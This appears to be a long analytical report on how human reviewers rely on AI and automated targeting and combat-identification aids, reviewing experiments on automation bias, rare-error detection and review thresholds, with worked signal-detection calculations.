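An identification friend or foe (IFF) aid gives a signal when it identifies a friend, whereas an AI targeting aid gives one when it identifies a possible target. The closest match to an AI recommendation in IFF experiments is therefore an unanswered query, since both encourage the operator to fire. A soldier who trusts a missing reply too much may kill a friend, and a reviewer who trusts an AI recommendation too much may approve an attack on a civilian.

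### Experiments with unreliable aids

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001), 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, averaging 27 percent compared with 13 percent for disuse.

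Misuse may have caused fewer errors than disuse despite its higher rate. Suppose 27 percent is the share of the aid's wrong answers that misled the students, and 13 percent is the share of its right answers that they failed to use. Over 226 slides, an aid that is right 90 percent of the time gives about 23 wrong answers and 203 right ones, so the students would make about 6 errors through misuse and 26 through disuse. With an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, they would make about 24 errors through misuse and 18 through disuse. Misuse at a constant rate causes fewer errors as an aid improves, because the aid gives fewer wrong answers.

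The students judged only whether a soldier was present, not whether he was friend or enemy. Kogler's Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested conditions closer to combat. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets, using rifles fitted with an identification aid that was correct either 100 or 60 percent of the time. They also wore goggles that reduced their vision by different amounts.

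The aid's reliability and the goggles both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, and the effect of reliability depended on how well they could see. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, but with only 12 soldiers, Kogler could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Contrary to expectations, the aid did not increase reaction time enough to matter in practice, so speed alone is a poor reason to do without such a check.

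Two Canadian simulations compared IFF with position tracking, which displays friendly troops as dots on a map. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) asked volunteers to play an infantry soldier at a checkpoint and shoot only enemies. In the first experiment, 24 people did the task with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF light, and with a hand-held tracker. Both aids raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, and neither was significantly better than the other.

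Both aids gave correct information throughout that experiment, and every figure was either a friend or an enemy. Anyone without a friendly signal was therefore an enemy, which would not hold if civilians were present.

### What people do with information about reliability

Operators can calibrate their reliance on an aid only if they know how often it is wrong. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether giving operators this information helps. Their 24 participants used a simulated IFF aid that could respond "unknown" to either an enemy or a friend without a working transponder. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was.

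They measured reliance by how far each person's threshold for shooting moved when the aid was available. The distance of a threshold above the midpoint between the target and non-target curves, often called response bias, can be calculated from the two rates:

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

To see why this measures reliance, suppose a soldier's own eyesight gives a d′ of 2 and the two errors are equally bad. If 80 percent of the targets that return "unknown" are enemies (odds of 4 to 1), the soldier's best threshold for those targets is 0.69 standard deviations below the midpoint (ln(4)/2). If two-thirds are enemies, the best threshold is only 0.35 below. A soldier who uses the same threshold in both cases is ignoring the difference in the aid's reliability.

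Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately. Those who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those with more trust tended to rely on it more, but belief in its reliability did not correlate directly with reliance. Training could therefore teach people how reliable the aid is without changing how they shoot.

In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when the display they used during the task combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately. For an AI targeting aid, the useful figure to show beside a recommendation would be the chance that this object is a target in this region, rather than a figure from a balanced test.

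A warning can also fail to help. In the second Canadian experiment, Bryant and Smith delayed the tracker's positions by 10 seconds. Participants completed one block of trials before they were told about the delay and another afterward. False alarms rose sharply in both blocks, and the warning made no significant difference. When the tracker returned to real time, false alarms fell back to their earlier level.

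The warning may not have helped because knowing that a dot is 10 seconds old does not tell a soldier where the friend is now. He still has to guess which way the friend has moved, or disregard the map and look for other evidence. The warned block always came second, so habits from the unwarned block may also have persisted. Either way, warning people that data may be out of date does little to prevent errors unless they also know what to do about it.

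The delay did not significantly change d′, but this is weak evidence that people could still distinguish friends from enemies equally well. The hit rate stayed about the same, and d′ falls if false alarms rise while hits do not. For example, with a hit rate of 95 percent, d′ is 3.3 when the false alarm rate is 5 percent and 2.5 when it is 20 percent. The experiment had so few participants that it probably could not detect the fall in d′ reliably.

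### Thresholds that move too little

In laboratory detection tasks, people usually adjust their thresholds in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but not far enough. When targets get rarer, for instance, they become more cautious, but less than the cost rule requires. Human factors researchers call this "sluggish beta", where beta is the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The best threshold is 1.10 standard deviations above the midpoint. The table compares observers who stay at the midpoint, move halfway to the best threshold, or move all the way.

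| Shift from the midpoint | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 143 | 37% | 159 |
| Half of what is needed | 67 | 55 | 55% | 87 |
| All of what is needed | 46 | 16 | 74% | 70 |

The halfway shift prevents about four-fifths of the avoidable errors, so moving the threshold too little does fairly little harm in this case. The harm becomes serious when targets are very rare. In the running example, the best threshold was 4.57, and a halfway shift from the midpoint of 1.5 gives 3.04. That threshold would produce about 49 hits and 120 false alarms. If a miss counts as one unit of harm and a false alarm as ten, the total harm is about 1,250 units, compared with 97 at the best threshold and 100 with no recommendations.

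People may adjust their thresholds too little because they underestimate how rare targets are, or because they dislike missing so many real ones. Few operators would intuitively choose a threshold that misses 94 out of 100 targets. Software that displays "8 percent likely to be a target" does the base-rate calculation for them, provided that its probabilities are calibrated. This is probably more useful than showing a raw score and a reminder that targets are rare.

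Experiments on combat identification provide only indirect evidence of this shortfall. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, used the same kind of simulation but made the appearance or behaviour of some figures less typical. Participants seemed to lower their thresholds slightly when enemies had uncertain cues, and to raise them much more when friends did. Their ability to tell friends from enemies (d′) did not change significantly. Bryant and Smith did not vary how common targets were or the consequences of each error, so their results are better evidence for the direction in which people shift their thresholds than for the claim that people shift them too little.

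The stated stakes can also affect people's thresholds, which makes laboratory results harder to apply in the field, where orders and recent losses would change the stakes. Participants in earlier Canadian pilot studies had worried so much about shooting friendly forces that they were reluctant to fire. The researchers comparing IFF and tracking therefore told participants that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage. Participants without an aid still leaned towards holding fire.

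### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between future officers and civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

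Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft under time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then saw an answer from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

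The main results cover only the five easier rounds, in which all three features were at least partly visible and people could check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
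| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the first comparison look low because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. By design, the advice was wrong about half the time. Counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates. Cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 95 percent intervals for the adjusted rates, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

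The researchers call the last row algorithm aversion, but it includes people who already agreed with the advice. Each cadet had five easy trials, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, so they cannot have left out the many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

If the advice was right in 258 of the 516 trials, the 229 cases in which cadets did not switch make up 89 percent of those 258. But the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice. If they did equally well on the easy trials, about 199 of their 258 first answers were already right and only 59 needed correcting. Cadets corrected 29 of those, so by this rough estimate they rejected useful advice about half the time. Wrong advice misled them in 20 of about 199 cases in which they had started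 with the right answer, or 10 percent.

The cadets were therefore fairly good at telling useful corrections from harmful ones, at least when they could check the picture. The estimate also undermines the study's conclusion that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, because most of the apparent rejections were probably agreements.

The reason the cadets did better than the public is less clear. They had more knowledge and experience of AI, and West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and responsible use. But the two groups also differed in sex, nationality and skill. The public identified only 52 percent of practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. The cadets still did better after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and AI background, but five practice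 rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The public also took part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid because the aircraft task does not require knowledge of AI, but they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source, whether an AI or a person, as extensively tested. In the experiment, advice from the "tested" source was wrong just as often as other advice, though in a real force a well-tested system probably would be more reliable. The researchers interpret the extra switching as a sign of calibrated trust. An impressive accuracy figure from a vendor could also make operators more willing to switch, even if the system is no more reliable.

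The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger 2024 study of 9,000 adults, so the two studies are not independent. In the larger study, people with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more prone to automation bias before longer training reduced it.

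The West Point results only partly fit that curve. Cadets had a stronger AI background on average, but background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group people were in. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people with expert knowledge, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

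### Serving personnel and explanations

The largest recent military experimental study found aversion to AI instead of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

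In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he helped conduct, in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. He argues that scholars have repeatedly assumed automation bias in targeting without testing it, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

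The study is strong evidence that military personnel don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence that they reject enough bad recommendations. Suppose only 50 of 100 proposed strikes are justified. If reviewers approve 80 when a person proposes them and 70 when software does, they trust the software less but still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes on its advice.

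An explanation that makes people accept more recommendations helps if those recommendations are right, but it could make a wrong target more convincing if it repeats an outdated database entry, as it might have done for the school in Minab. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. A better test would give people explanations for both right and wrong recommendations and measure whether they became better at telling them apart.

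Dobos and other Australian researchers had 81 officer cadets watch video clips and decide whether to shoot a person who approached friendly troops carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. Labels like those of image-recognition software were correct, incorrect or absent. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to disregard the labels. They limit this conclusion to relatively straightforward situations of this kind. When a person can plainly see a camera, a label makes little difference, whether it is right or wrong. The labels only named objects, and a recommendation to shoot might have had more influence.

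These results seem to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief checks are probably wrong, and attribute the risk to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. Even if the reports are right, the experimental results could be too, because people who are sceptical in an experiment may approve targets quickly when their commanders demand many strikes and have already endorsed the list. If orders are the cause, changing individual attitudes would not solve the problem.

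No published experiment appears to have tested how serving personnel rely on a language model that recommends targets and answers questions about them. Experiments with fixed labels may be a poor guide to such systems, because a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong recommendation and give more reasons when a reviewer has doubts.

### What training can change

Military training can raise or lower people's trust in an aid. Patriot crews had learned to trust their software too much, while West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. The cadets did not switch to correct advice more readily than the public, though the measure was too crude to detect a modest improvement. A course that only warns people about automation bias could prevent some false alarms but cause more misses, so its designers should measure both.

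The experiments support telling people how reliable an aid is and showing that information with each recommendation. They give less support to general warnings, since a correct warning about the 10-second delay did not reduce false alarms. Crews probably need to practice responding to particular faults, for example by finding a second source when positions are late. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (2009) also calls for training that counters false expectations, such as the Gettysburg crew's belief that every friendly jet had landed. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the training.

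To find out whether training works, researchers would have to randomly assign similar operators to different courses and test them on the same task months later. Errors in the test would also have to be much rarer than in most experiments so far.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | 91 students | About 10, 25 or 40% |
| Kogler | 12 soldiers | 0 or 40% |
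| Bryant and Smith | 24 volunteers in each of two experiments | Never, or positions 10 seconds late |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | About half of the labels |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | About half of the advice |

Frequent errors let researchers learn a lot from each participant about how people handle bad advice. But they also give participants good reason to doubt the aid, and people may become less watchful when an aid is almost always right. If the AI advice in the West Point study had been wrong 1 percent of the time, the cadets' 516 easy trials would have included only about five pieces of wrong advice. To get 258, the researchers would have needed about 25,800 easy trials, or 109 for each cadet instead of two.

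Studying omission errors requires a different design, because Kahn and colleagues let participants correct an answer only after receiving advice. In a suitable test, the aid would sometimes fail to flag a real target, and the operator would have the picture and enough time to find it. Some objects should be civilian, and true targets should be rare, so that neither a recommendation nor the lack of a friendly signal is enough to justify firing.

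## What human review adds when the machine is usually right

Only 1 object in 1,000 in the running example is a true target. At the original threshold of 1.5, the reviewer had to find a few targets among thousands of false alarms. When the threshold is raised to its best value, 4.57, about 96 percent of the recommended objects are targets, so she now has to notice an occasional false alarm.

Two rates describe the human reviewer's work. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects. The false-rejection rate, r, is the share of right recommendations she rejects.

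### When review does more good than harm

At 90 percent precision, 1,000 recommendations include 900 real targets and 100 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones and rejects a tenth of the right ones stops 50 wrong strikes and loses 90 targets. At 99 percent precision, the same reviewer stops 5 wrong strikes and loses 99 targets.

With p for the precision before review, and C_FA and C_M for the costs of a wrong strike and a lost target, review does more good than harm when

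(1 − p) × c × C_FA > p × r × C_M

which rearranges to

C_FA ÷ C_M > [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [r ÷ c]

| Precision before review | Wrong strikes stopped | Targets lost | Precision after review | Review pays if a wrong strike is at least this many times as bad as a lost target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 64% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 50 | 90 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 5 | 99 | 99.4% | 19.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 99.9 | 99.94% | 200 |

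The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the machine improves, she has fewer errors to find and more correct answers that she could wrongly overturn.

She can do better by rejecting less often. Her two rates correspond to a d′ of 1.28 for telling wrong recommendations from right ones. If precision is 99 percent and a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a lost target, rejecting a recommendation is justified only when what she sees is at least 9.9 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. By that rule, she would stop one or two of the 10 wrong strikes and lose seven or eight of the 990 targets, for a small net benefit. Some apparent complacency is therefore a sensible response to an accurate machine. It is a mistake if a wrong strike is far more than ten times as bad as a lost target, or if the machine is less accurate than she thinks.

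A rejection can send the case to a second reviewer, whereas the table counts every rejected target as lost. At 99 percent precision, the first reviewer rejects 104 recommendations. Suppose an equally skilled colleague checks only those 104, makes errors independently of the first reviewer, and the force cancels a strike only if both reject it. The two reviewers then stop 2.5 wrong strikes and lose 9.9 targets, so review is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least about 4 times as bad as a lost target, instead of 20 times.

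New evidence can help more than a second opinion. In the earlier example of a watched house, another day of footage exposes 80 percent of false targets and loses 10 percent of real ones. At those rates, using another day of footage on the 104 rejected cases would stop 4 wrong strikes and lose 9.9 real targets. The break-even ratio would fall to about 2.5.

### Rare events are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and research on it in visual search dates largely from a 2005 paper by Wolfe and colleagues. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates can rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent just because targets become rarer. The paper pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications and finds that people demand more evidence before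 reporting a rare target, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) does not reliably change. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

The rare target in these experiments is a tumor or a weapon, whereas someone reviewing accurate software is looking for a rare wrong recommendation, so the effect would make her approve too many recommendations.

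The size of the effect in targeting is uncertain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Target reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. But if a force records nearly every strike as a hit, its reviewers do get steady feedback, and they learn from it that wrong recommendations are rare.

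Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. Mind wandering does not easily explain a stable d′, because inattentive reviewers should also become worse at telling cases apart. Reviewers who have set their threshold too high need a reason to expect errors, while those whose minds wander need shorter shifts or fewer cases.

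### When the aid is almost always right

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested whether people also overlook the rare errors of a good aid. Participants searched for a perfect T among shapes that looked like an L, while simulated software drew a box around anything it identified as a T. The software was right in 50 to 95 percent of the images, depending on the group. Some boxes marked an L in an image with no T, an error participants could discover just by looking inside the box.

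| | Software right in 80% of images | Software right in 90% of images |
|---|---|---|
| False boxes that participants rejected | 97% | 89% |
| Unmarked Ts that participants found | 67% | 52% |

Participants who worked without software found about 74 percent of the Ts. When the software missed a T, people using it were less likely to find that T than people working without it. Better software still improved the overall result. Participants classified 80 percent of images correctly without software, 87 percent with the worst version and 97 percent with the best.

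The decline in vigilance was less clear in three later experiments, whose participants lacked the recruitment platform's top qualification. In one group, people rejected 41, 33 and 55 percent of false boxes when the software was right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. These experiments are weak evidence that higher accuracy makes people less careful, but better evidence that many people accept machine errors they could detect at a glance.

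Research on other kinds of automation generally supports the link between reliability and complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies in which people were more likely to be complacent with highly reliable systems. In one, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls it logical for people to check reliable advice less, which agrees with the calculation above.

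However, reviewers do not always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision after seeing a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent against 85.0), because at the chosen threshold the AI flagged more healthy women. Cancers were more common in the study than in ordinary screening, so it did not test how people handle rare events.

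### Holding fire when most figures are enemies

The same reversal of base rates occurs in ground combat when nearly everyone a soldier meets is an enemy. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), Wilson, Head and colleagues had students with infrared guns clear the rooms of a building, shooting people who wore hats and sparing those who did not. In a second experiment, students stood still while a person repeatedly appeared in a doorway, wearing a cap forwards to represent a friend or backwards to represent an enemy.

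| Share of figures who were enemies | Friends shot, first experiment (7 students) | Friends shot, second experiment (13 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4.8% | – |
| 89% | 23.5% | 32.7% |

The first experiment was very small, and each student met only four friends when enemies were most common. The second experiment had more trials and showed the same pattern. Students in the second experiment who fired faster also shot more friends.

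Trained soldiers make these errors too. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017), 20 infantry soldiers with live ammunition were shown silhouettes for 0.6 seconds each and were supposed to shoot 80 percent of them. After watching a documentary about trains, the soldiers wrongly fired on 32 percent of the no-shoot silhouettes. After 49 minutes of a monotonous number task, they fired on 48 percent. Their aim was no worse, so a marksmanship test would not have revealed the problem.

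Wilson and Head both attribute such errors to a habit of firing that builds up over repeated shots and that people cannot suppress in time. Others think people fail to take in what they are looking at. *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (Bedi, Russell and Helton, 2024) describes the dispute. If habit is the cause, the results apply mainly to decisions made in a second or two. A reviewer who has approved 99 recommendations in a row may develop a similar habit of clicking "approve", but she has more time to stop herself. No experiment cited here tests this.

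### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 percent of real targets and, in tests on randomly chosen non-targets, mistakes 5 percent of them for targets. She now checks 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, she wrongly approves 5 of the 100 false targets and rejects the other 95. She also approves 810 of the 900 real targets, so precision rises from 90 to 99.4 percent.

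As with a second screening stage, though, objects that the software misidentified are more likely to fool her too. If 60 of the 100 do, she stops only 40 wrong strikes and precision rises to 93.1 percent. Her test record is the same in both cases, so testers would have to measure her catch rate on the software's own false alarms to tell which applies.

Ten more people looking at the same picture may mistake the same 60 objects for targets. Checking a different source, such as a day of footage that exposes 80 percent of false targets, would reduce those errors from 60 to 12.

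Reviewers can also repeat the machine's errors because they see its answer first. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes 920 AI-assisted reviews by pathologists. They missed a diagnosis 35 times, and the AI was also wrong in 19 of those reviews, which came from six cases. In four of the six, pathologists had made the correct diagnosis when they reviewed the slide without the AI, so the slides alone don't explain those mistakes.

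Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can make things worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of them, and the majority of seven students missed even more. This can happen even if errors are independent. If each of three reviewers has a chance c of catching an error, the chance that at least two of them catch it is

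c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

which is lower than c whenever c is below 50 percent. Three reviewers who each catch 40 percent of wrong recommendations would catch only 35 percent by majority vote. If any one of them could stop a strike, they would catch 78 percent. But if each also rejects 10 percent of real targets, they would lose 27 percent of those, which is a strong reason to give rejected cases a second look.

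### Judging before seeing the advice

The most direct way to keep a reviewer's errors separate from the machine's is to hide the machine's answer until she has recorded her own. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites medical research in which readers over-relied on the machine most when its marks appeared at the start rather than after their first decision.

Letting people choose when to see the computer's marks has mixed results. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching mammograms missed 26 percent of cancers when the marks appeared automatically and 32 percent when they had to ask for them, but false alarms fell from 30 to 17 percent when they had to ask.

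In targeting, hiding the box on the screen may not be enough, because a reviewer who receives only recommended objects knows the machine's answer as soon as a case arrives. A blind test would mix in objects that the software did not recommend. With 1,000 recommended objects and 1,000 others in random order, about half of what she sees would be non-targets, which would give her a reason to expect them. She might also find some targets that the software missed. This would double the work, which planners of deliberate strikes may have time for but air defence crews do not.

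### Warnings and planted test cases

Warnings about machine errors have worked somewhat better in medical and laboratory tasks than the warning about delayed positions did in the Canadian combat simulation. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people about the software's drawbacks reduced over-reliance on it while preserving its benefits. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people who were warned reported noticing errors, compared with 82 percent of those who were not. Matzen and colleagues also found that people rejected more false boxes when instructed to look out for the software's errors in general. Telling them to look out for false boxes in particular worked no better.

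Planted cases go further by making the errors that reviewers look for less rare. Many countries require airport X-ray systems that project fake guns or explosives into images of travelers' bags and tell the screener afterward that the threat was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with 102 students searching for a T that rarely appeared. Mixing 50 images with known targets among 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

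When students looked for both a T and an O, and researchers planted mostly one letter, the planting helped mainly with that letter. Planted errors in targeting would therefore need to resemble the actual errors in the software's output and its data. If testers plant only civilian trucks labeled as launchers, reviewers may learn to examine trucks closely and still approve a school that an old database lists as a barracks.

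Other studies found that methods that reduced misses also increased false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, where 20 percent of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. Among the images that came with feedback, raising the share of cancerous cells from 20 to 50 percent reduced misses but increased false alarms. For someone reviewing targets, a false alarm would mean wrongly rejecting a target.

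Testers can also use planted cases to measure how good a reviewer is. At 99 percent precision, 1,000 recommendations contain only 10 real errors, and nobody knows which they are. If testers add 90 planted errors, the share of wrong cases rises from 1 to about 9 percent. If the reviewer catches 45 of the planted errors, her catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent, at least for errors like the planted ones. Testers would also need confirmed targets to measure how often she rejects correct recommendations. And they would need a reliable way to remove every planted case before anyone assigns a weapon to it.

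Epping and colleagues got their best results by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They averaged the answers of nine people and used cells with known labels to correct for the tendency to underestimate rare cancers. With the unbalanced feedback, this cut misses to about 9 percent, from 28 percent with a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers. False alarms were only about 3 percent. Correcting each person's answers without correcting the average increased misses.

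### Which scores should go to a person

Reviewers' time is most valuable on cases where the software is uncertain. Two thresholds can mark the lower and upper limits of this middle band, and both follow from the same costs as the single threshold.

Let P be the probability that an object is a target. Near the top of the range, the choice is between acting on the recommendation without review and sending it to a person. Review prevents an expected harm of (1 − P) × c × C_FA and causes an expected harm of P × r × C_M, so it is better when

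P ÷ (1 − P) < (c ÷ r) × (C_FA ÷ C_M)

Near the bottom, the choice is between discarding the object and sending it to a person. Review rescues a target with probability P × (1 − r) and lets a wrong strike through with probability (1 − P) × (1 − c), so it is better when

P ÷ (1 − P) > [(1 − c) ÷ (1 − r)] × (C_FA ÷ C_M)

If the reviewer catches half of the errors and rejects a tenth of the targets, and a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a lost target, she should see only objects whose odds of being a target are between 5.6 and 50 to 1, or a probability between 85 and 98 percent. The next table applies this to the running example and adds a better reviewer, assuming that both reviewers make errors independently of the score.

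| Reviewer | Band sent to review | Targets struck | Non-targets struck | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (strike above 91%) | – | 5.8 | 0.24 | 96.6 |
| Catches 50%, rejects 10% of targets | 85–98% | 7.8 | 0.31 | 95.3 |
| Catches 90%, rejects 5% of targets | 51–99.4% | 19.6 | 0.67 | 87.1 |

The mediocre reviewer barely improves on the software alone. The better one makes it worthwhile to consider much weaker recommendations, and the force finds more than three times as many targets. But the expected number of non-targets struck also nearly triples. That is acceptable under the assumed trade-off between the two, but it might surprise a commander who introduced review to reduce wrong strikes. He could instead keep the old threshold and use the better reviewer only to remove errors, which would cut the expected number of non-targets struck from 0.24 to 0.02. Accounting for reviewers'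 time also narrows the band from both ends.

The pathology results support sending uncertain cases to people, since all six cases in which the AI and a pathologist were both wrong had low confidence scores. Exempting the highest scores from review is riskier, because the upper limit relies on probabilities that are hard to test and a classifier can be very confident about an outdated target. A force that checks high scores less closely should therefore still examine a random sample of them in full.

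### A controller for human checks

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, of the US Army War College, expect a large war to produce thousands of possible targets in a short time. If an analyst had to inspect each one again, the targets would wait in a queue. Their paper, *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a controller that would decide how many steps of the targeting process a person must check.

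The controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100, the AI's confidence in a detection and the risk tolerance that the commander sets with a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. A risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. This activates four rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule calls for minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) human involvement, and the controller takes the weighted average of these values. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

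| Human involvement | What people check |
|---|---|
| Maximum | The output of every step |
| Moderate | Any detection or risk assessment that fails a strict threshold, and the final decision |
| Minimum | The final decision only |

A person always validates and authorizes the strike. Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to spot-check raw sensor data for targets the AI missed.

The rule that weighs wrong strikes against misses also supports adjusting review to the stakes. If friendly troops are about to be overrun, missing a real target is worse than usual. If a wrong strike were only as bad as a miss, instead of ten times as bad, the first reviewer's band would drop from 85–98 percent to 36–83 percent, and an object at 90 percent would no longer need her review.

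But the controller treats the AI's confidence as the probability of a true target. In the running example, a score of 0.99 calibrated on a balanced test meant a probability of only 9 percent in the field, yet the controller would class it as high confidence. The controller's second input also combines urgency and the risk to civilians, which are separate judgments. A commander may be in a great hurry while fighting in a city full of civilians, and a single input cannot represent both conditions.

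The final human decision is weakest as a safeguard when human involvement is at its minimum. The officer then receives a finished case that no person has checked at any earlier step, from a system that has nearly always been right, and people are most likely to miss a rare error under those conditions. Lowrance and colleagues call this decision a failsafe but have not tested it, and they list experiments with the controller as future work. Those experiments should include planted errors with high confidence scores, because only the officer at the end could stop them.

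### Limits on cases per hour

Fatigue and wandering attention are reasons to limit how many cases a reviewer handles, but none of these studies establishes a safe number. The 49 minutes the soldiers spent on a number task are at best a rough guide to how long anyone can approve targets attentively.

Limiting how many recommendations each reviewer checks works only if it also limits strikes. Suppose that precision is 90 percent, that a 20-second check catches 10 percent of wrong recommendations, and that a ten-minute check catches 60 percent. In an hour, one person could do 180 quick checks and stop 1.8 wrong strikes, or do six thorough checks and stop about 0.4. If unreviewed recommendations go ahead anyway, the quick checks prevent more harm. If they have to wait for review, thorough checks let through 4 wrong strikes for every 100 recommendations, compared with 9 for quick checks.

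Waiting also means losing some targets, since they will move before anyone reviews them. Planners can reduce that loss by adding reviewers or by reviewing fixed sites in advance. If the software still produces recommendations faster than people can check them, the force has to raise the threshold or accept shorter checks.

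## What meaningful human control requires of an accurate system

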